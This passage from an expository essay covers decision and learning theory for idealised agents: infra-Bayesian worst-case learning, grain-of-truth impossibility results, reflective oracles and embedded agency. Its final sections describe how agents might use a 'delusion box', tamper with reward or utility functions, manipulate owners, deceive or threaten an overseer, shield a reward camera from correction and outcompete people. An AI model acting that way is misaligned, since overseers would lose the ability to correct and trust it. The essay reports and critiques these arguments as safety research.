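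The rule still depends on the list and gives no guarantee against an opponent who isn't on it. The rule also becomes useless if the list is too long. In Hutter's pair of environments, where each punishes forever the first action that the other rewards, tossing a coin gives a regret of about 1/2 in each, and no policy can have lower regret in both. So when the list contains every computable environment, every policy has a regret of at least about 1/2 in some environment.

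### Outside the class

Bayes' rule can only compare hypotheses that the prior includes. Suppose a player is sure that a coin lands heads either 20% or 90% of the time, but the coin is fair. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds favour 20% by about three trillion to one. The player now expects to gain 20 cents from a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays $1 on tails, but the ticket loses 10 cents on average. More tosses will make the player more confident. Thompson sampling uses the same posterior and fails in the same way. Its guarantee does not apply here because it requires the prior to include the true environment.

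The player could instead adopt the vaguer hypothesis that the probability of heads is somewhere between 20% and 90%. This is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. If the player judges each option by the worst distribution in the set, the ticket loses 50 cents and the player declines it. The set includes the fair coin, which both original hypotheses left out. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time would still be outside the set, and the worst case could then be too optimistic.

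Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning based on such sets. A player can assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, and each hypothesis may be a set, which the player judges by its worst member. This separates uncertainty the player can express as probabilities from uncertainty it has no basis for quantifying.

Judging by the worst case also requires a new way to update. Suppose a red or a blue light comes on, each with probability 1/2. After red, the player chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.4 and a gamble. Under hypothesis 1, the gamble gives 1 and the blue light gives 0. Under hypothesis 2, the gamble gives 0 and the blue light gives 1.

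| Option | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in advance to take the safe 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Plan in advance to gamble | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Take the safe 0.4, judged after red | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gamble, judged after red | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The player plans to gamble but changes its mind after ordinary updating on red. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the infra-Bayesian solution, which carries forward the value of the branches that didn't happen. The 0.5 expected from blue under hypothesis 2 still counts after red, so the comparison gives the same result as before.

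Aryal and colleagues also tested an infra-Bayesian program on a choice between two slot machines, one that pays off 70% of the time and one that pays off 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program had no estimate of the probability of being in a risky world, while the Bayesian programs started with either a correct estimate or a badly wrong one.

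| Worlds that are risky | Program | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian program with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. Thompson sampling's guarantee applies to the long run, and the damage came early. The infra-Bayesian program avoided this early damage, but its cautious policy led to about 100 times as much regret as the Bayesian program had in mostly safe worlds.

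The comparison favours the infra-Bayesian program in one respect, since its designers had included the risky worlds in its set. Worst-case judgment can't protect a player from a danger that the set leaves out, and it can increase the effect of an imaginary one. If White's set contains the punishing world, departing from the drawing policy is worth 0 in the worst case, however unlikely that world is.

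### Learning a guarantee

A player who assumed the worst about everything would learn little. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) shows how a player can learn which guarantees hold. In this framework, a hypothesis gives a set of possible distributions for each action, and nature may choose any of them each round, even in response to the player's past behaviour. For example, a hypothesis might be "this opening scores at least 0.7 on average, however the opponent replies".

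Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best worst-case reward available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not nature's choices. For a class of problems with a linear structure, they prove a bound on total regret that grows roughly as √T over T rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the bound on regret per round falls to about a tenth. They prove a similar result for repeated episodes with finitely many states and actions, where the previous best bound grew as T^(2/3).

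The player therefore doesn't need to be able to model the opponent's exact behaviour, as long as some hypothesis correctly describes part of it. If several hypotheses do, the player eventually does at least about as well as the best of their guarantees. The theorem gives no guarantee if none does. A very vague hypothesis is easier to satisfy but guarantees less, and a useful one might need almost as much detail as a full model of the opponent. The bounds also assume that the same guarantee is available in every round or episode, so they don't cover mistakes the player can't recover from.

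Appel and Kosoy's method isn't computationally efficient. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient one for the special case where each hypothesis is a set of linear equations about the average outcome. Their player is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do under it, and its regret is still roughly √T. They also prove that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, which means they are widely believed to have no efficient solution.

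## Proofs about opponents who model the player in return

Most of the guarantees so far require the player's class to contain the true environment, or at least a correct partial description of it. If the environment is passive, like a slot machine, a cautious player can work toward this by enlarging the class, because the machine's odds don't depend on what the player believes. An opponent who models the player is harder to include, because the opponent's moves depend on the player's prior. When the player changes the prior to include the opponent, the opponent may play differently.

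*Embedded Agency* compares this to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Any map will be wrong, however many routes the mapmaker considers.

### Matching pennies against someone who knows the player's prior

In matching pennies, a player and an opponent each show one side of a coin at the same time. The player wins if the sides match, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the player cares only about the current round and believes that the opponent shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before the first round. After the opponent has shown heads in h of n rounds, the player's probability of heads in the next round is (h + 1)/(n + 2), by Bayes' rule. The player shows the more probable side, or heads if both are equally probable.

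The opponent knows all this, works out what the player will show, and shows the other side.

| Round | Opponent's heads and tails so far | Player's probability of heads | Player shows | Opponent shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | 1/3 | tails | heads |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 2/5 | tails | heads |

This pattern continues forever, and the player loses every round. The opponent is alternating between tails and heads, a strategy that isn't in the player's class. The player instead becomes more and more certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin, and expects to win about half the time.

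Suppose the player adds this alternating sequence to the class, with a prior weight of 0.1. The probability of heads in the first round is now 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the player opens with tails. The opponent works this out too and opens with heads, which rules out the new hypothesis. The opponent's moves become heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. This sequence is also outside the class, and the player still loses every round.

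Adding more strategies to the player's prior can't help as long as the opponent can compute the player's move. In every round, the opponent shows a side to which the player gave a probability of at most 1/2, so the player's mixture gives the opponent's first n moves a probability of at most 1/2^n. But if the opponent's actual strategy had a prior weight of 0.01, the mixture would always give those moves a probability of at least 0.01. This is a contradiction after seven rounds, because 1/2^7 is less than 0.01. A smaller weight only delays the contradiction, so the strategy can't have any positive weight.

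This player's prior lacks a grain of truth, meaning that it gives zero probability to the environment the player actually faces. A universal prior doesn't guarantee a grain of truth here. AIXI's class contains every computable opponent, but no program can compute AIXI's moves, so an opponent who always counters them isn't in the class.

The same difficulty arises when two players are trying to learn about each other. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, consider a second player that adds the first player's best response to its class. This changes the second player's mixture, and therefore possibly its own best response, which the first player's class may not contain. If the first player adds that response, its own best response may change too, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best responses of players whose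 beliefs range over that same class. According to *Embedded Agency*, assuming that the truth is in the class may be unrealistic in ordinary learning problems, but in games it may be self-contradictory.

### Learning with a grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) shows how much players can learn if they do have a grain of truth. The players repeat a game forever. Each knows their own payoffs, sees everyone's past moves, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and maximises expected discounted payoff. They don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume the others are rational.

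Each player's beliefs must assign positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use. Giving those strategies positive weight is sufficient but not necessary.

Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players then learn to predict future play, and that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. More exactly, for any margin ε there is a time after which the probabilities of future play are close to those of an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by such a change. This is an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which may have many equilibria.

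*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses one of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each strategy in the class either sets a round for its first defection or never defects first, and it defects forever once either player has defected.

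A player who believes the opponent is using one of these strategies only has to choose when, if ever, to start defecting, so the best response is in the class whatever the prior. For example, a patient player who is sure the opponent will defect in round 20 should defect in round 19. Two patient players who each think the other will probably never defect first may cooperate forever, while two who each expect the other to defect in the first round will both do so. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the players reach.

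### Two impossibility results

The economist John Nachbar showed, in papers from 1997 and 2005, that the grain of truth is hard to get for richer classes. For many repeated games, including matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of the following properties, as Wyeth and colleagues state them:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: the class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping heads and tails.
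- Purity: for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one whose every move has more than some fixed probability under the random one.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see when the player's best response is deterministic. Caution and symmetry mean that the class contains an opponent who computes this response and shows the other side. By learnability, the player learns to predict this opponent, and so could start matching it every time. But the supposed best response never matches it, so it cannot be a best response. Purity extends the argument to players who randomise, because it guarantees a deterministic strategy from which to build the opponent. Because the result depends on purity, a class of essentially random strategies might escape it.

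Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that each player is uncertain about the other's payoffs, but make no assumptions about the players' class, prior or learning rule. In their example, two people play matching pennies for ice cream, milkshakes, cola and chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose both players predict each other well. If one were certain to show heads, the other would predict this and settle on a reply, and then one of them would want to switch. So at least one of them must be randomising. But a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. If winning with heads is worth 3, winning with tails is worth 2, and losing is worth 0, the two tie only when the opponent shows heads with probability 0.4. If winning with heads is worth 3.01 and the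 probability is still 0.4, the player always shows heads.

After any number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so a player has only finitely many possible predictions. If the value of each prize can be any real number in some range, the chance that any of these predictions produces an exact tie is zero. Therefore, in any given round, at least one player is predicting badly.

The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to patient players, whose longer plans make the proof much harder. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the actions. If small, private random amounts are added to the payoffs before play starts, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't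 approach equilibrium. A player can make occasional bad predictions and still count as learning to predict, as long as the average squared error goes to zero.

The theorem depends on private payoffs that vary continuously. If the prize is always a dollar and everyone knows its value to both players, each can toss a fair coin and correctly predict that the other will too. With private payoffs, a player may know exactly how often each of Harsanyi's types would have produced the moves so far and still mispredict almost every individual opponent.

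This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which applies only if the players' beliefs are compatible with the actual strategies. Foster and Young point out that the long-run frequencies of moves can still approach equilibrium even when the players predict badly. In the table above, both players show heads half the time, as they would in equilibrium, but one of them wins every round.

### An oracle for programs that predict each other

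If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle to avoid this. AIQI also relies on this idealised device. A program can ask the oracle whether some program outputs heads with probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

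The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output heads with probability above 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would always output tails. Always answering no would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with probability exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle may answer at random.

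In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to give the first general solution to the grain of truth problem. Their class of strategies consists of all those that a program can compute with access to random bits and one particular reflective oracle. This includes every ordinary computable strategy. Wyeth and colleagues later extended the solution.

The class also contains a strategy that mixes all the others and can serve as a player's belief about an unknown opponent. Some programs never produce a move, but the oracle fills in the missing probability, so the mixture's probabilities still add up to 1.

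The best response to this belief is also in the class. For example, suppose the player calculates that heads will win with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4. The player constructs a program that outputs heads with probability (1 + 0.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6, asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, and shows heads because the answer is yes. If the two sides were equally good, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle might answer at random, but then either side would be a best response. The oracle is needed because a program that only approximates the two values may never determine that they are equal.

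Players with these beliefs therefore have a grain of truth about each other. Wyeth and colleagues prove that in any known, computable repeated game these players satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, so play approaches equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually show each side about half the time.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this class because the class violates purity. It contains a random strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the t-th program's move and then plays a different one. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from some program on the list, so it eventually makes a move that the random strategy would never make.

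Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the class contains only countably many strategies, and arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs aren't possible in this setting. The oracle also has enough freedom in filling in missing probabilities to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal. The impossibility result still holds if people's tastes vary continuously, since the solution avoids it by excluding such payoffs.

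The players can also start without knowing the rules, or even that they have opponents. For this case Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, because ordinary Bayesian players may consider exploration too dangerous. The probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response then approaches 1 in any computable game, including one long game that never repeats. Like the earlier long-run guarantees, this doesn't rule out an irreversible mistake.

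Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning a program can produce approximations that eventually converge to the right answers, though nobody can tell at any given point how close they are. The players are therefore computable in the limit too. AIXI is harder to compute, since no program's approximations always converge to its action.

The solution is still far from practical. The players need unlimited computing power, and the convergence theorem gives no limit on how long they need to learn. All the players must also use the same reflective oracle, out of many possible ones. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real people, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. Even if the players meet these requirements and converge, each will win only about half the rounds of matching pennies, because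 both have learned to avoid exploitation.

### When the player is part of the environment

The players in these theorems still stand outside the environment and send it actions. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game through a controller and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. It contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She can't store a full model of that world because she is smaller than it is, and her own choice is one of the facts about the world.

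This causes a problem for the first maximum in the formula for the best action, which compares what would happen after each action. Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she knows her own program, she may already know that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then zero, so the probability of any outcome given that she takes it is 0/0, which is undefined.

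Replacing probabilities with logic can make things worse. Suppose an agent searches for proofs about how much it would get by taking each bill. It takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 is better, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5, and the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent can prove S, so an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

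One possible response is to keep the agent from ever being certain what it will do. This avoids dividing by zero, but doesn't ensure sensible predictions. In another example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects disaster if it goes right, so it keeps going left.

Occasional random exploration would show the agent what the right path is like. But an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habit. An interviewer who can read a job applicant's intentions might not foresee a random theft, but would refuse to hire a habitual thief as a security guard. An applicant who learned only from random thefts could conclude that stealing is profitable.

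### Agents that predict their own actions

One way to put AIXI inside its environment is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations, as a single sequence produced by one program. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this joint AIXI. Every action is evidence about which program is running, so a program can gain weight by predicting the agent's actions well. This differs from the chess construction, where the player's moves weren't evidence about the opponent because the player chose them.

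Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent learning even in a trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on a high probability that the reward will equal the action. AIXI's usual predictor learns this rule whatever the actions are.

The proof requires an adversary to choose actions that no program could generate. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever act this way, so the result shows that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would fail in practice. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1 restores learning in every deterministic computable environment. It is an open problem whether this also works when the environment is random.

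Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023, keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the environment. It plans only one step ahead, choosing the action that will work best if it later behaves as it predicts. As it learns to predict its own improved choices, each new choice builds on them. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same effect in agents that plan k steps ahead. Once such an agent can predict its own k-step planning, planning another k steps on top of that has the effect of planning 2k steps, and so on.

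Self-AIXI can learn to predict its own policy only if the class of policies it considers includes that policy, a requirement called a grain of truth. Its designers assumed such a class without constructing one, and Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct it. The argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour is still incomplete because it relies on a further technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any class.

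### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues return to a single model for actions and observations. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", which are rules that generate both its actions and its observations. If a universe contains a similar agent, the first agent's own action is evidence about what the other will do.

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and suppose an agent gives these invented weights to four universes:

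| Agent | Opponent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.4 |
| defects | defects | 0.4 |
| cooperates | defects | 0.1 |
| defects | cooperates | 0.1 |

An agent that doesn't treat its own action as evidence thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so the agent defects. An agent that updates on its own action thinks the opponent will cooperate with probability 0.8 if the agent cooperates and 0.2 if the agent defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks the opponent's choice will match its own with a probability above 5/7, or about 0.71.

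The first agent follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. The second follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Philosophers have long disagreed about which is right, and playing against an exact copy of oneself is a standard test case. A causal theorist argues that the agent can't affect the copy's choice, and that defecting scores higher whatever the copy does. An evidential theorist answers that two copies will do the same thing, so the agent will get 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

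Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory partly because it allows more cooperation, and partly because current machine-learning models estimate this kind of conditional probability. These are reasons to find the theory useful, but they don't answer the causal theorist's objection.

The framework replaces Nash equilibrium with two concepts. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how similar the agents are. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents respond to their true similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach subjective embedded equilibria, and under further conditions embedded equilibria. Two copies of an agent can therefore settle on cooperating in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

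They also argue that a prior favouring short programs makes agents expect others to be somewhat similar to themselves. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. Describing an agent and its copy takes only slightly more than 1,000, so the prior gives far more weight to the universe with the copy. Any particular opponent may still not be a copy, and its moves may soon show that.

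Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles to give these agents a grain of truth. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor whose class includes universes containing agents that use the same predictor. Their proof that it exists shows that such mutual prediction is consistent, but it doesn't provide a runnable program.

Their agents must also give every possible history a positive probability, which prevents the 0/0 in Emmy's choice between the bills. A class can meet this condition by including a universe where everything happens at random. But as with AIXI, the guarantee of accurate predictions covers only the actions the agent takes, so an agent that always goes left may still be wrong about what would happen if it went right.

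## Proofs and thought experiments about the success detector

A player that always goes left may never learn what the right path is like, but it can tell how the left path turned out. Some players can't tell even that. The success detector may depend on facts the player never observes, or the player may be able to change what the detector reads.

### A player who has to judge its own success

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) studies a player who needs help from a partner whose language it doesn't know, such as a computer connected to an unfamiliar printer. A referee sees the state of the world and decides whether things are going well. In the terms used so far, the partner is part of the environment, and the referee is a success detector that reads the environment's hidden state. Unlike Hutter's agents, which receive a reward in every round, this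 player learns the referee's verdict only if the world happens to transmit it.

The interaction goes on forever. In each round, the referee records a success, records a failure or gives no verdict. The player achieves the goal if the failures eventually stop and the successes keep coming. Early failures don't prevent the player from achieving the goal, but no finite record can show whether the player achieves it, so the main theorem is about the long run.

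The player itself has only a sensing function, a test of its own memory that outputs 1 if things seem to be going well and 0 if they don't. The function needs two properties:

- Safe sensing: if the player is failing at the goal, the function outputs 0 infinitely often. It can be wrong about success for a while, but not permanently.
- Viable sensing: with a suitable partner, the function eventually stops outputting 0, so the player can recognise success once it has reached it.

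Safety and viability are each easy to get without the other. A function that always outputs 0 is safe, and one that always outputs 1 is viable.

In one example, the world gives the player bits to print, one at a time. One printer prints each bit as sent, and another flips it. If the player never sees the page, it gets the same information with both printers, and every bit it sends comes out wrong on one of them, so no strategy works with both. A player that knows which printer it has can easily use either. If the player also gets feedback from the world on whether the last bit printed correctly, it can start by sending bits unchanged and switch to flipping them after the first failure.

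### Trying strategies in turn

Goldreich and colleagues prove that sensing of this kind lets a single strategy succeed with every helpful partner in a class. The player needs a list of strategies, each with its own sensing function. Every function must be safe with every partner in the class, and for each partner at least one strategy on the list must have viable sensing.

The player follows the first strategy on the list. During a grace period, it ignores any 0s the function outputs, because they may reflect earlier mistakes. After that, it moves to the next strategy at the first 0.

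The proof has two steps. First, the player eventually stops switching strategies. If it kept switching, it would reach a strategy whose sensing is viable with the actual partner, and it would never leave that strategy because the sensing produces no 0s after the grace period. Second, the strategy the player stays with achieves the goal. If it were failing, safe sensing would produce infinitely many 0s, but the 0s have stopped.

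A good strategy may also produce a 0 by bad luck. To allow for this, the player can go through the list repeatedly, trying strategy 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on, so that every strategy gets more chances.

This method assigns no probabilities to the possible partners, but the order of the list plays a similar role to a prior. A player who suspects that the printer uses a certain format can try that format first. The player doesn't have to predict the partner, because a wrong guess still leads to success in the end as long as something on the list works.

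The theorem requires that a good strategy works from whatever state earlier attempts have left. A partner who locks the player out after three wrong tries doesn't meet this condition. Resetting the partner helps because it undoes the damage from a bad attempt.

Sensing can be safe even when the partner lies. If a partner offers two factors of 8,051, the player can check them by multiplying. For some harder problems, the player can use an interactive proof, a series of random challenges that a partner defending a false answer will probably fail. Goldreich and colleagues use such proofs to build sensing functions for a player who relies on a more powerful computer.

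### A password that nobody can guess quickly

Trying strategies one by one can take a very long time. Goldreich and colleagues prove that in general no method does much better. Their proof uses a partner who requires a password.

Take any goal that the player can't achieve alone and a partner who can help with it. Suppose the partner now stays silent unless each message begins with a secret password of ℓ bits. The partner is still as helpful to anyone who knows the password, but to everyone else it is like the lock in Hutter's example.

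In m rounds the player can try at most m passwords. If the password is ℓ random bits, the chance of having found it is at most m/2^ℓ, which is one half after 2^(ℓ−1) rounds. If the referee gives a verdict every round, the expected number of failures is therefore at least 2^(ℓ−2). Some password must give at least this average, which is 262,144 failures for 20 bits. If the referee can leave rounds undecided, the bound falls to 2^((ℓ−3)/2), or about 362, because an undecided round isn't automatically an error.

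As with the lock, no strategy avoids this cost, and a prior helps only if it happens to favour the actual password.

A partner who reveals more than whether a guess was right could be much easier to work with. If the partner answered each wrong guess with "higher" or "lower", 20 guesses would be enough. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that for some natural classes of partners, the overhead grows only with the logarithm of the partner's position on the list.

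### The delusion box

Safe sensing has to hold for every strategy on the list. Suppose a camera watches the printer, and one strategy is to hold a photograph of a perfect page in front of the camera. The sensing function then outputs 1 forever. A player that reaches this strategy before a good one will stay with it, even without intending to deceive anybody.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this problem with a "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the player. The player can program the box to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use it.

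An agent that maximises reward would program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to having a working box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has a working box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if honest play would earn the maximum when there is no working box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever p is above 1/(2 − r), and may also use it at lower values of p.

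| Average reward from honest play, r | Uses the box at the latest when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

These thresholds favor honest play. If the agent expects to earn r from honest play whether or not there is a box, and nothing from trying to use a box that doesn't exist, it switches once p is above r.

A goal-seeking agent has a fixed test instead of a reward signal. The test outputs 1 when the agent's observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If a real win takes 10 steps and a fake one takes 3, the agent uses the box if p is above 2^(3−10), about 0.8%. The detector D in the chess example has the same weakness if it reads only what the player sees. D could also read the player's actions and give 0 to any history in which the player used the box, but the designer would have to anticipate every way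 of faking a win.

The third agent tries to predict its observations, so it would make the box produce predictable ones. The fourth agent tries only to learn as much as possible, not to win. It is the only one with no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing new from observations it has chosen itself.

Ring and Orseau present most of these points as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and assume that the agent has explored enough to believe the box exists. The reasoning for the first two agents requires little more than the arithmetic above. They also consider a reward-maximising agent whose environment can rewrite its program. In a simplified case, the agent can get full reward from the box as long as its program stays intact, so maximising reward amounts to surviving. They suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating,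 and then use the box.

### Detectors that can change

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the reward with a fixed utility function on the history of actions and observations. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch illustrates the problem with rewards by imagining an agent that is rewarded whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. A clever agent could threaten Bob, deceive him or have somebody else take his place to get the reward. With a fixed utility function, the agent's utility does not depend on such a button.

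Restating the goal as a formal objective isn't enough to predict much about how an agent will behave, because any deterministic policy fits some utility function on histories, much as in McGregor and colleagues' theorem. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a fixed function on its observations, and it still uses the delusion box.

If the function is stored in physical memory, somebody might rewrite it, and the agent then needs a rule for which version counts. A commenter on Heinisch's post gave an example in which the agent chooses A or B twice, and a program replaces its utility function with another between the choices.

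| Choices | Original score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the coming swap starts with A, expecting to choose A again and score 10. After the swap it chooses B instead, and A followed by B is the worst outcome by the original scores. An agent that judges by the final scores also chooses A and then B, but for this agent that outcome scores 10. Heinisch notes that this second kind of agent will tamper with its own goals whenever it can. A third kind judges by the original scores but predicts that it will follow the new ones later. It starts with B, because it will then choose B again and score 1 instead of −1.

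Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend the principle of current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. A chess-playing agent of this kind has no reason to rewrite its function to reward losing, because it expects that it would then lose the game. This answers another commenter on Heinisch's post, who objected that any physical machine has to compute some measure of success and will therefore choose to change that measure. The principle protects the function but not its input, so it doesn't solve the delusion box problem.

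Dewey also described value learners, which are uncertain about their utility function and treat some observations as evidence about it. *Value learners and wireheading* considers a drone that delivers sandwiches to an owner who wants either ham or cheese, each with probability 0.5. The drone has a reason to ask first only if it judges the delivery by what it will believe after hearing the answer. The post points out that this does not by itself give the drone a reason to change its own goal, because the rule for learning the utility function is abstract. Rewriting a memory chip changes the goal only if the rule counts the rewrite as evidence.

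The rule itself can still be bad. Suppose the drone can find ham 60% of the time and cheese 90% of the time. If it asks an open question, it expects to succeed 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75% of the time. If the rule also counts an answer that the drone has talked the owner into, the drone can persuade the owner to ask for cheese and succeed 90% of the time. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

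### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never distinguish the message about its goal from what the message refers to. Suppose a camera reads a scoreboard and sends a program a reward of 1 whenever the board shows that the program has won. Every game so far fits both the hypothesis that winning produces the reward and the hypothesis that the camera's reading produces it.

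The program can test the second hypothesis by changing the scoreboard after a loss. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1%, wins 60% of its games and expects to play 1,000 more. If the test works, the program gains 0.4 per game, or 400 in total, so at a probability of 1% the expected gain is 4. If the test loses it one game's reward, the expected loss is about 0.6. So the program runs the test, and the reward arrives because the camera sends it. The designers could send a reward of 0 whenever they catch the program tampering, but that is also a message, and it fits the hypothesis that only the message matters.

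An agent that has reached this conclusion also has a reason to protect the camera from anyone who might correct it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports Cohen's conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. To get from an ambiguous reward to that conclusion, the argument needs several assumptions:

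- The agent comes up with hypotheses at least as well as a person, so it thinks of the one about the camera.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and runs experiments that are worth their cost.
- Its prior doesn't strongly favour the hypothesis the designers intended.
- Testing the difference is cheap under both hypotheses.
- Its actions are rich enough to affect the camera.
- It can get past the people who would try to stop it.

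One objection to the fifth assumption is that a program like Deep Blue, which can only choose chess moves, can't interfere with its scoring however much computing power it has. A related objection is that a program would interfere only if doing so were easier than the intended task. A program that already wins 99.9% of its games gains almost nothing from changing the scoreboard. These are good reasons to doubt that every reward-maximising program would interfere, but they don't apply when the goal is difficult and the agent can act freely in the world.

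Another objection is that trained systems may not optimise reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* raises this question, along with the question of whether such systems "get reward" at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, and the resulting program might have a goal related to chess, or no particular goal. Evolution is roughly comparable, since it selected for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. The idealised agent maximises reward by definition, so the objection only weakens the step from that agent to the programs people train.

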